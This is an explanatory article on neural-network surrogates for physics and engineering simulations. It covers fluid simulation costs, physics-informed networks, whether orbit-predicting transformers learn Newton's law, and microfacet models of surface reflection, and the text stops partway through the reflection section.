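# Accuracy and understanding when neural networks stand in for physics and engineering simulations

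## Surrogate models, and what it means to understand a simulated system

A surrogate model is a fast computer model that imitates a slower one, or that imitates a physical system directly from measurements. Engineers use surrogates when they need thousands of answers and cannot wait hours or days for each, for example to compare wing shapes or to control a machine while it runs. Many surrogates are now neural networks, and some predict more accurately than the programs they replace. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) see this as a change in the aim of using AI in physics, from finding explicit equations to building predictors that give people little theoretical understanding. How much people learn about a system from a surrogate is a separate question from how accurate the surrogate is, and it depends first on what the surrogate replaces.

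### What a simulator computes

A simulator is a program that computes a system's behaviour by solving its physical equations numerically. These are usually partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. For water, and for air moving well below the speed of sound, the standard ones are the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations:

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{g}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0$$

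Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ its pressure, $\rho$ its density, $\nu$ its viscosity and $\mathbf{g}$ any outside force per unit of mass, such as gravity. *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* quotes Justin Beroz, who runs a turbulence company, describing the equations as "essentially Newton's second law, applied to a little fluid parcel". The left side is the parcel's acceleration. Its first term is the change in velocity at a fixed spot, and its second is the change due to the parcel moving to where the flow is faster or slower. The right side is the sum of the push from high pressure towards low, the friction that evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parcels, and the outside force. The last equation requires that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it.

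The difficulty comes from the drift term, which multiplies the velocity by its own variation in space. Because of this term, adding two solutions does not give a third, and large eddies break up into smaller ones. A simulator covers the region with a grid, replaces each derivative with a difference between neighbouring grid points, and advances in small time steps. The error shrinks as the grid gets finer, so the grid must be fine enough to capture the smallest eddy that matters and large enough to contain the largest.

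Engineers measure that spread of sizes by the Reynolds number, $Re$, the ratio of the fluid's inertia to its viscous friction. In *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering turbulence problem*, Li, Kunz and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation needed for direct numerical simulation, which resolves every eddy, grows as $Re^{2.91}$. A tenfold rise in $Re$ therefore multiplies the work by about 800. For large-eddy simulation, which resolves the bigger eddies and approximates the smallest, the work grows as $Re^{2.72}$, so the same rise multiplies it by about 500. Industrial flows can reach a Reynolds number of a billion. This is far beyond the reach of even the largest turbulence grids so far, which have 32,768 points along each side, some 35 trillion in all, according to *Scalings and simulation requirements in two-phase flows* (2025). Much industrial work therefore relies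 on Reynolds-averaged models, which compute only the mean flow and use an approximate formula for all the turbulence. Their computation grows only with the logarithm of $Re$, but they are unreliable where a flow separates from a surface, since no universal rule links the mean flow to the turbulence.

### Fitting a surrogate

To build a surrogate of a simulator, an engineer runs the simulator $N$ times and records each input $x_i$ (a wing shape and a wind speed, say) with its output $y_i$ (the resulting flow). The surrogate is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. Training is the search for the parameters that make the average squared error as small as possible:

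$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_\theta(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2$$

The quantity $L$ is the loss function. (Research on explainable AI also uses "surrogate" for a simple, readable stand-in for a complicated model, which is nearly the opposite; Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, take care to keep the two senses apart.)

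$f_\theta$ can be a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights start out random. An optimiser then computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times on small batches of data. A first exercise in *Physics-based Deep Learning* (Thuerey, Holl and colleagues, 2021) uses a network with one input and layers of ten, ten and one units. Even that network has 141 parameters, and unlike $\nu$, none of them has an assigned physical meaning.

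The same exercise shows that minimising squared error can lead a network to average valid answers into a wrong one. The network receives a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and should return a $y$ whose square is $x$. For the training answers, Thuerey and colleagues chose at random between the positive and the negative root. The average squared error is then smallest midway between the roots, so the network learns to predict values near zero, which are wrong for almost every $x$. Smoke above a candle rises straight and then swings to one side or the other, and averaging the two outcomes likewise gives a straight plume that is not physical. When the exercise instead penalised the gap between $y^2$ and $x$, an identical network learned to return one of the two roots over most of the range.

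A physics-informed neural network (PINN) carries this idea over to PDEs. Its loss has a second part, which measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation at a set of sample points:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{PDE}}(\theta)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily a violation counts. The penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, because training can allow a small violation if that improves the fit elsewhere. *Surrogate-data-enriched Physics-Aware Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts PINNs on this point with numerical simulation, which aims to keep the laws of physics intact. The builder of a PINN of this kind has to write the equation into the loss, so the network does not discover it.

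### Where the data come from

What people can learn from a surrogate depends a good deal on where its training data comes from. If the data comes from a simulator, people already know the governing equations, because someone wrote them into the program, and a surrogate trained on the output cannot reveal a new law of motion. The surrogate also inherits the simulator's limitations and adds its own approximation error. For that reason, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends returning to the full simulator whenever an input lies outside the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of situations the model learned from.

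Even when the equations are known, there can be a great deal left to discover about what they imply. Engineers had used the Navier–Stokes equations for well over a century before anyone knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated, machine-checked proof that it does not, because the equations can develop a singularity in finite time, with the velocity growing without limit. That proof used an outside force. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, had proved the same result without one. Having the equations also does not answer engineers' more modest questions, such as which feature of a body causes most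 of its drag, when the flow will separate, or whether a handful of large-scale quantities would be enough to predict the rest.

Laboratory measurements reflect everything the real system does, including effects that the accepted equations omit. Florian Schaefer of New York University pointed out to Kovac that the Navier–Stokes equations are themselves an approximation, valid only in a limited regime. In the same article, Beroz estimated that developing a new aeroplane takes up to a decade and 30 billion dollars, with roughly half of both going on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests because the software is not good enough to replace them. A surrogate trained on measured data might capture a regularity that nobody has written down. This also applies to measurements of light reflecting off a surface, because the usual formulas are deliberate simplifications. But measurements are noisy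 and expensive, and there are seldom enough of them.

Weather reanalysis lies between the two. To reconstruct past weather, a forecasting centre runs a physical model of the atmosphere over past decades and repeatedly corrects it towards observations from ground stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. This produces a complete record on a regular grid, and GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather network, was trained on one such record. The record mostly reflects the real atmosphere where observations are dense, but relies more on the physical model where they are sparse. A surrogate can therefore learn real behaviour that the physical model handles badly, because the corrections bring it into the data, but it can also learn some of that model's mistakes. The uncertain part of the physics is the combined effect of processes too small for the grid, especially clouds, rather than the basic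 laws of moving air.

### Accuracy, mechanism and understanding

In *Gears vs Behavior*, John Wentworth imagines a sealed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Contest organisers collect hundreds of thousands of readings of both, release 70 per cent for training and keep the rest for scoring. The winning entry, a combination of machine-learning methods, predicts the wheel's rotation very precisely, but it does not represent the gears and cannot be used to predict what someone would find on opening the box. A row of three gears and a row of five can turn the wheel in exactly the same way, because the middle gears pass the motion along without changing the overall ratio, so no amount of crank and wheel data can distinguish the two boxes.

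Wentworth accepts that such a model is fine while data are abundant and nothing changes. It becomes unreliable when someone attaches a motor and drives the crank faster than any hand did, because it must then predict outside its training distribution. It fails completely when someone flips a previously untouched switch that disconnects the gears. A person who can see the gears can see what the switch does, though with the motor they would also want to know how strong the teeth are. The box's behaviour does give some clues about what is inside. If the wheel's motion depends only on the crank's current motion, the box probably holds no flywheel.

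The example separates three properties that people easily confuse when they say that a model "captures" a system. The first is predictive accuracy, which is how close the model's outputs are to the true ones on a stated set of test cases. Researchers measure the error on cases held back from training, and the choice of cases can decide the result. Li and colleagues trained two neural-network corrections to a Reynolds-averaged model on the flow over a series of hills at a Reynolds number of 5,600, where both fitted about equally well. They then raised the Reynolds number in stages to 37,000. One correction predicted an unrealistically short region of separated flow, and its error grew. The other, which they had constrained to follow a known rule for how mean speed rises with distance from a wall, kept a nearly constant error.

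A model has encoded mechanism if it contains variables and relations that correspond to the causes at work in the real system. By Wentworth's criterion, a model with gears makes predictions about a system's internal parts, so inspecting those parts could refute it even if all its predictions about the system's external behavior were right. To apply this test to a trained network, researchers would find an internal quantity that tracks some part of the real system, compare it with measurements of that part, and then change it to see whether the output responds as the real system would. Having moving parts is not enough. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device, had physical gears and predicted eclipses and the positions of planets, but Shalyt and colleagues note that it did not represent gravity or orbital mechanics.

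Human understanding is a person's ability to explain a system and to say what would happen if its parts or conditions changed. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts a usable test from philosophers of science, that someone understands a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context. For example, a person who understands the gearbox can say at once that adding a gear to the row would make the wheel turn the other way. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) also requires that people be able to challenge a claim and, where necessary, reject it.

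A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A black box is a model that people use only through its inputs and outputs, because its inner workings are unknown or unreadable. It might well encode the mechanism in a form that nobody has deciphered. Simulators contain the equations in their code, yet Palar and colleagues describe complex simulators as opaque in practice, and say that surrogates inherit that opacity and often make it worse. Philosophers disagree about whether an opaque model can still help someone understand the system.

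### Why a readable model may fit less closely

A compact formula has few adjustable parts, so a reader can consider what happens as each one grows, as with the viscosity above. Having few parts also limits the shapes the formula can take, so it misses any bend or threshold in the real behaviour that its author did not foresee. A network with thousands of weights can follow the bend, but its representation of the bend is spread across those weights. *Generalized Task-Driven Design of Soft Robots via Reduced-Order FEM-based Surrogate Modeling* (2026) gives a small-scale example, in which surrogate models predict an actuator's force from its drive setting and deformation. Polynomials gave readable formulas, but even higher-order ones fitted poorly for bellows with internal constraints. Small neural networks were much more accurate, but they were slower to evaluate and liable to respond less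 predictably just outside the training data.

This expectation is reasonable but unproven. The Navier–Stokes equations are compact, with only a density and a viscosity to set, and they describe real flows very well within their regime, but solving them takes a lot of computation. The conflict arises when someone wants a model that is fast as well as readable and accurate. Its severity depends on whether the system has a short description at the scale the user cares about. If it does, a formula with the right terms can be as accurate as a network, and should be more reliable away from the data. *Courant* (2026) presents a neural surrogate for PDEs designed to combine accurate predictions with legible internal variables. Shalyt and colleagues would like AI to return to explicit theories, but they raise the possibility that some discoveries will rest on mathematics that AI systems cannot explain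 to people, in which case trying to understand them might only slow progress.

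## Why a close fit does not reveal the mechanism

The winning entry in Wentworth's gearbox contest predicted the wheel's behavior without representing the gears. Neural networks can easily do the same, because they can fit almost any smooth relation between inputs and outputs, whatever produced it, and training compares only outputs.

### A fit to almost anything

At the end of the 1980s George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, Kurt Hornik and others proved what mathematicians now call universal approximation theorems. In the best-known version, $f$ is any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs $K$, and $\varepsilon$ is an error as small as one likes. Some network with a single layer of $m$ hidden units then stays within that error over the whole range:

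$$\max_{x\in K}\Big\lvert f(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\Big\rvert<\varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma$ is the fixed nonlinear function inside each unit, which can be any continuous function other than a polynomial.

The case of a single input shows how this works. A unit that turns negative values into zero produces a ramp, which is flat up to some threshold and then rises steadily. Subtracting a second ramp that starts slightly later leaves a step, which rises and then levels off. Adding enough steps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve as closely as desired, including the curve of wheel angle against crank angle. Such a network amounts to a table of values, and the same method would fit a share price.

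The theorems establish only that a suitable network exists, not how many units it needs or whether training will find it. They also cover only inputs inside $K$. The staircase stays flat beyond its last step, whatever the real system does. Trained networks are rarely plain tables, and some contain recognisable physics, but a network can fit well without any.

### What small swings leave open

Training minimises the average error over the training distribution. A situation that never occurs there adds nothing to the loss, whether the network would get it right or wrong. A rare situation adds very little, which is one way a learned weather model can score well overall and still fail on record-breaking extremes. Testing on held-back cases does not expose the problem if those cases come from the same distribution.

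A pendulum makes the gap easy to measure. If $\alpha$ is its angle from the vertical, $\ell$ its length and $g$ the strength of gravity, it obeys

$$\frac{d^2\alpha}{dt^2}+\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\alpha=0$$

For small angles $\sin\alpha$ is nearly equal to $\alpha$. Replacing one by the other gives the textbook period $T_0=2\pi\sqrt{\ell/g}$, which is the same for every width of swing. The true period depends on the widest angle $\alpha_0$:

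$$T=T_0\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\varphi}{\sqrt{1-k^2\sin^2\varphi}},\qquad k=\sin\frac{\alpha_0}{2}$$

The integral cannot be expressed in elementary functions, so physicists use approximations. In *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, Lima and Arun compare several of them, including Bernoulli's 1749 formula, $T_0(1+\alpha_0^2/16)$, with the angle in radians. The results below are for a pendulum one metre long.

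| Widest angle | True period | Constant-period model | Bernoulli's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.010 s | 2.006 s (0.2% low) | 2.010 s (under 0.001% low) |
| 45° | 2.087 s | 2.006 s (3.8% low) | 2.084 s (0.1% low) |
| 90° | 2.368 s | 2.006 s (15.3% low) | 2.316 s (2.2% low) |

At 90 degrees the true period is 1.18 times the small-swing value. Lima and Arun put the typical error of stopwatch timing at about 0.1 per cent, and the constant-period model's error exceeds that only above 7 degrees. A student who timed only smaller swings with a stopwatch could therefore not tell the models apart. On a rigid rod, the true period grows without limit as the starting point approaches the upright position, but Bernoulli's formula gives only about 1.6 times $T_0$. Someone who understands the pendulum expects the long period, because near the top gravity pulls almost along the rod and hardly moves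 the bob sideways.

Suppose an engineer trains a network on swings of up to 90 degrees, all timed on Earth with the same pendulum. The network could be more accurate than the constant-period model on every test swing. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the periods would be about two and a half times as long, but the network could not predict this because gravity never varied in its training data. The constant-period formula gets that factor right because it contains $g$. It therefore encodes more of the mechanism, even though it is less accurate on the test data.

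A network trained only on small swings still outputs a number for a large one. The loss does not determine that number, so it depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some explanations of the data over others that fit equally well. This bias comes from the network's architecture, the training procedure and any earlier training. Every learner needs an inductive bias. Loosely put, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function at all could have produced the data. An algorithm that extrapolates well in physics has a bias that suits physics, whether by chance or by design.

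### Many computations, one function

Even complete data on a system's outputs would not determine what happens inside a network that fits them. The simplest case is a network with two layers and no nonlinear function, which computes $y=W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)x$$

The two networks give identical outputs for every input, but the hidden values are $W_1x$ in one and $MW_1x$ in the other. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) illustrates this with a random walk through such networks, in which the weights and hidden values drift continuously while the output stays fixed. The networks along the walk differ in their sensitivity to noise and in how easily a simple readout can recover information from them. Nonlinear units rule out most choices of $M$, but an engineer can still renumber the units in a layer, or double the weights entering a ramp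 unit and halve those leaving it, without changing any output.

Networks that produce the same output can differ internally by more than relabelling. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so that each network draws one picture. In one network that draws a skull, the symmetry of the face is visible in the internal patterns and in how changing a weight alters the picture. Networks that learn the same skull by conventional training usually represent its two sides through separate, tangled pathways. A surrogate of a symmetric physical system could similarly produce symmetric outputs without using the symmetry that explains them.

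### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which made accurate prediction possible. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also explains tides and falling stones. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. A foundation model is a large network trained once and then adapted to many tasks. Much of its appeal rests on the hope that learning to predict also leads to deeper knowledge, such as Newton's law.

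They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets, whose positions were recorded every week or every six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins so that the network could process positions much as it would words. The network predicted new orbits extremely well, with a mean squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position. But the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every path was an exact ellipse, and Kepler's description fitted the training data as well as Newton's.

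Their main test, the inductive bias probe, examines how the network extrapolates after a little more training. Newtonian mechanics summarises each moment of an orbit in a state, made up of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues built 100 small data sets, each pairing 100 points on orbits with the values of some simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each data set, meaning that they trained it a little further, and then collected every copy's predictions for the same new inputs. For a pair of inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, the probe measures how closely the predictions agree:

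$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on data set $D$, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over data sets. If the network extrapolates from the Newtonian state, each copy should give similar predictions for inputs in nearly the same state. The transformer fell far short of the standard for comparison, an "oracle", which was a simple model that received the true state directly. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

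A more direct test used the force itself, which Newton's law gives as $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$ for a planet of mass $m_1$ at distance $r$ from a star of mass $m_2$. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest. They had rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest had length one, which removed the masses from the problem. For a nearly circular orbit like the Earth's, the correct answer was therefore an arrow of nearly constant length pointing at the sun.

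They next fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 systems. They then applied symbolic regression to its predictions, using a computer to search for a short formula that fit them. The search produced a different formula for each of five random samples of the predictions.

| Sample | Formula found for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\dfrac{r\,\big[1.45+\sin\big(1/\sin(r-0.24)\big)\big]}{1+m_2\,r}$ |
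| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five do not contain the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in every sample.

These formulas suggest that the network's predictions had no consistent dependence on mass and distance. They do not show that the network stored laws, because a symbolic regression returns the best-scoring formula it can find even when the numbers follow no law. The oracle also had an easier task because it received the masses, and a light planet's own mass can hardly be inferred from its path. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the network two known forces from each test orbit, enough to determine the product of the masses. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the search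 returned $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$, which is still wrong. A small further test used three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which much stronger models have since replaced. They received an orbit with a few force values, without being told that these were forces, and mostly predicted the remaining values badly.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network may learn only as much of the state as its training task requires. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The earlier training still helped with a new task, raising a transformer's accuracy at predicting which player had more pieces from 75 to 96 per cent. Networks that scored better on the probe also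 tended to do better on such new tasks.

### Three changes that brought out the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the network received its data and added three inductive biases to correct it.

One was spatial smoothness. Sorting positions into 7,000 bins discards the fact that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Each bin starts with a random internal code, and the network has to learn from examples which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these codes captured only 86 per cent of its variation, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without a reliable map a network cannot compute a distance, let alone an inverse square. In small trials with sine waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the map's shortfall depends on the number of bins $V$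 and the amount of training data $D$:

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation that the readout captures. Using fewer bins helped more than enlarging the network's internal codes. Supplying the coordinates as continuous numbers eliminated the problem, because the input then already contains the map.

With continuous coordinates, small errors accumulated over a rollout, where each prediction becomes the next input, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. This may be why Vafa and colleagues got better results with bins. To make rollouts more stable, Liu and colleagues mixed random noise into the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from imperfect inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every data size they tried.

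The network now predicted well, but it did so in Kepler's way. Newton's law emerged only with temporal locality, a limit on how far back the network could look. The reason for the limit lies in the form of the law. Force determines acceleration, and over a short time step $\Delta t$ the acceleration is roughly the change between one displacement and the next. For a planet at position $\mathbf r$ around a star of mass $M$,

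$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)\approx2\,\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r(t)}{\lvert\mathbf r(t)\rvert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Two positions are enough to compute the next one from the force, but too few to fit an ellipse by its shape alone. When the network was limited to two positions, a linear readout of its internal activity recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with only about 0.9. When it was given 100 positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

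The network that could use more of the past also made more accurate long forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from the last two. Choosing the network with the better predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one without the force law. This is the clearest evidence in the orbit experiments that higher accuracy does not always mean a network has learned the mechanism, since the two networks differed only in how much of the past they could use.

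It is less clear how well the method would work for an unknown law. A window of two positions builds in the fact that the law is second-order, which Newton had to discover. Every orbit also had the same central mass, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended on position alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a readout requires knowing in advance which quantity to look for. A readout also shows only that the force is recoverable. A stricter test would alter the network's internal representation of the force and check whether the planet's predicted path changed. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

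### Whether the test damages the network

Another explanation of the original result is that the transformer had learned about force and the fine-tuning erased what it had learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They froze its weights and trained only a linear readout on its internal activity, instead of fine-tuning the transformer. Across 50 tests on systems outside the training distribution, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was only 0.45 for a linear readout of the raw positions, so the network's processing had made the force much easier to recover. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

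Internò and colleagues also looked for the cause of the damage. The original training data covered a range of star masses, but the fine-tuning data contained only one, so the optimiser could reduce the error without keeping everything the network had learned. Weights in the deeper layers changed by about a tenth. Speed and distance became harder to read from the units that had changed most, while mass remained readable. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's forces pointed roughly away from the sun instead of towards it.

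Fine-tuning can also hide a failure. In a simulated supernova, every network that Internò and colleagues tried predicted the explosion badly, and readouts from the frozen networks could not recover the explosion's internal energy, with errors of around 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent. The network learned to predict internal energy during fine-tuning, so the low error was not evidence that it had already learned this in its original training.

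Their case for hidden physics is weaker than the headline correlation suggests. The frozen readout was off by about 25 per cent on average and did poorly for Venus and Uranus. The best formula that symbolic regression extracted from it had a $1/r^2$ term, but it also had a leftover sine term and lacked a factor for the masses. They also report recovering the energy of a turbulent gas as 1.48 times its pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. Pressure was one of that network's inputs, so this was a much easier task than recovering the force.

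The two studies are compatible because a frozen readout shows what information a network holds, while the inductive bias probe shows what the network relies on when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several quantities can be recovered from a network's activity, a readout cannot show which ones the network uses. The orbit network may be an example, since its predictions on familiar systems were far more precise than anyone could compute from a force with a 25 per cent error. Either the linear readout misses much of the network's information about force, or the network predicts by some other route, such as the ellipses that Liu and colleagues found. The distinction matters less to users, who mostly adapt foundation models by fine-tuning them and have little use for information that is lost in fine-tuning.

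### Weights that look random

Other researchers have looked for physics in the weights themselves. Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025), in *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, examined a PINN that they had helped to train on the flow of a thin gas past a regular array of cylinders. In a thin gas, molecules travel a long way between collisions compared with the size of the obstacles. The ratio of the two lengths is the Knudsen number, $Kn$. When it is small the Navier–Stokes equations work well, and as it grows they break down. Physicists then turn to the Boltzmann equation, which follows the number of molecules $f$ at each position $x$ and velocity $v$. In one dimension and without outside forces it reads

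$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}+v\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=Q(f,f)$$

The left side describes molecules streaming freely, and $Q$ describes their collisions.

The network took the two coordinates of a point and $Kn$ as inputs and returned the gas's velocity, pressure and internal stresses at that point. It had nine hidden layers of 100 units each. Its training data came from a simulation that tracks random samples of molecules, and its loss also penalised violations of the conservation of mass and momentum.

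Tucny and colleagues expected the trained weights to visibly reflect the equation. On a regular grid, each point exchanges molecules directly only with its neighbours, so the matrix that advances the simulation has its non-zero blocks along the main diagonal and just beside it. The trained weights showed no such pattern. In the first and last of the deep layers, their values followed a bell curve centred on zero, much like random numbers. They conclude that the network and the simulation compute the same flow in largely different ways, and they ask whether insight might become a luxury in harder problems. They describe this as a single example, though a representative one.

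The finding shows that nobody can read the physics off these weights by inspection, but the physics could still be there. A bell curve shows how many weights have each value, but not which units they connect. If the weights were only random draws, replacing them with fresh draws from the same curve would still give the flow, but the result would be nonsense. Tucny and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the product of several random-looking matrices is itself effectively random. That holds for matrices drawn independently, but training adjusts all the layers together. Small changes to the weights can also matter a great deal. In the orbit network of Internò and colleagues, a shift of about a tenth in the deeper weights, which might barely show up in a histogram, accompanied a fall in correlation from 0.91 to 0.05.

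There was also little reason to expect the diagonal pattern in this network. The pattern depends on how the grid points are numbered, and renumbering them at random scatters the matrix's entries without changing the physics it describes. A network's hidden units have no natural order. The units of this PINN also didn't stand for grid points, since the network received one location at a time. The network represented the solution, whereas the diagonal matrix is part of the procedure for finding it. For example, in slow, steady flow between two flat plates, the speed at height $y$ is $u=\frac{G}{2\mu}\,y(h-y)$, where $h$ is the gap, $G$ the pressure drop per unit of length and $\mu$ the viscosity. This formula solves the Navier–Stokes equations exactly, but it doesn't contain the equations' diagonal pattern either.

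A better place to look is the network's activity, meaning the values its units take as it processes an input. Liu and colleagues found their force there, and PhysSAE, a method built for PINNs, also searches activity rather than weights. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, went as far as identifying a method of calculation. They trained transformers on the damped harmonic oscillator,

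$$\ddot x+2\gamma\dot x+\omega_0^2x=0$$

which also describes the small swings of a pendulum with friction. They listed ways of solving it, worked out which intermediate quantity each would need, and searched the network for those quantities with tests of both correlation and cause. The evidence favoured the matrix exponential, a standard numerical method that multiplies position and velocity by a fixed matrix to advance them one time step:

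$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\ \dot x\end{pmatrix}_{t+\Delta t}=e^{A\Delta t}\begin{pmatrix}x\\ \dot x\end{pmatrix}_{t},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-\omega_0^2&-2\gamma\end{pmatrix}$$

A successful search of this kind does not prove that the explanation is the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and several algorithms passed the same causal test. Anyone who claims to have found a network's mechanism therefore has to rule out the alternatives as well as confirm the favoured explanation.

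## Neural models of how surfaces reflect light

Reflection is a good case for comparing physical formulas with neural networks because researchers have fitted both to the same measurements of reflected light. The standard formula treats a surface as a collection of microscopic mirrors, and each of its parameters has a physical meaning. Networks usually fit the measurements more closely. Several recent models put a network inside the formula or beside it, and they show how much of that physical meaning the parameters keep.

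### The BRDF and its three constraints

The bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF) gives how much light from one direction a surface sends in another. For light arriving from direction $\omega_i$ and leaving in direction $\omega_o$,

$$f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o)=\frac{dL_o(\omega_o)}{L_i(\omega_i)\cos\theta_i\,d\omega_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is the brightness arriving from a narrow cone of directions $d\omega_i$, and $dL_o$ is the brightness it produces in direction $\omega_o$. The angle between the incoming light and the surface normal $n$, the line perpendicular to the surface, is $\theta_i$. Its cosine appears because slanting light spreads over a larger area. Each direction takes two angles to describe, so the BRDF depends on four. Three are enough for isotropic materials, which look the same when turned about the normal and include most plastics but not brushed metal. The BRDF has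 separate values for red, green and blue.

A physically possible BRDF obeys three constraints:

$$f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o)\ge 0,\qquad f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o)=f_r(\omega_o,\omega_i),\qquad \int f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o)\cos\theta_o\,d\omega_o\le 1\ \text{ for every }\omega_i$$

Positivity means that the bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF) is never negative. Reciprocity means that swapping the lamp and the viewer leaves its value unchanged. Energy conservation means that the surface cannot reflect more light than it receives. A perfectly matt surface has the same BRDF value, $k_d/\pi$, for every pair of incoming and outgoing directions. The integral of the cosine over the hemisphere is $\pi$, so the surface reflects a fraction $k_d$ of the light, and $k_d$ cannot exceed 1. A polished surface can have BRDF values far above 1 over a narrow range of directions, so the value for a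 single pair is not enough to check energy conservation.

Violations matter because a renderer, the program that computes an image, follows light through many reflections. If every surface returned 5 per cent too much light, a ray would be 63 per cent too strong after ten bounces. Some renderers also trace paths from both the camera and the lamp, and without reciprocity the two calculations give different results.

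### A surface made of tiny mirrors

Microfacet theory explains a rough surface as a landscape of flat mirrors too small to see. Robert Cook and Kenneth Torrance published the best-known early version for computer graphics in 1982. A common modern form is

$$f_r=\frac{k_d}{\pi}+\frac{F\,D\,G}{4\,(n\cdot\omega_i)(n\cdot\omega_o)}$$

The first term covers light that enters the material, scatters inside it and comes out equally bright in all directions. The second term describes the highlight. A flat mirror sends light from $\omega_i$ to $\omega_o$ only if its normal points halfway between them, along $h=(\omega_i+\omega_o)/\lvert\omega_i+\omega_o\rvert$, so the highlight depends on how many facets have normals that point along $h$.

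$D$ is the density of such facets. In the GGX distribution, now the standard choice, it is

$$D(h)=\frac{\alpha^2}{\pi\big[(n\cdot h)^2(\alpha^2-1)+1\big]^2}$$

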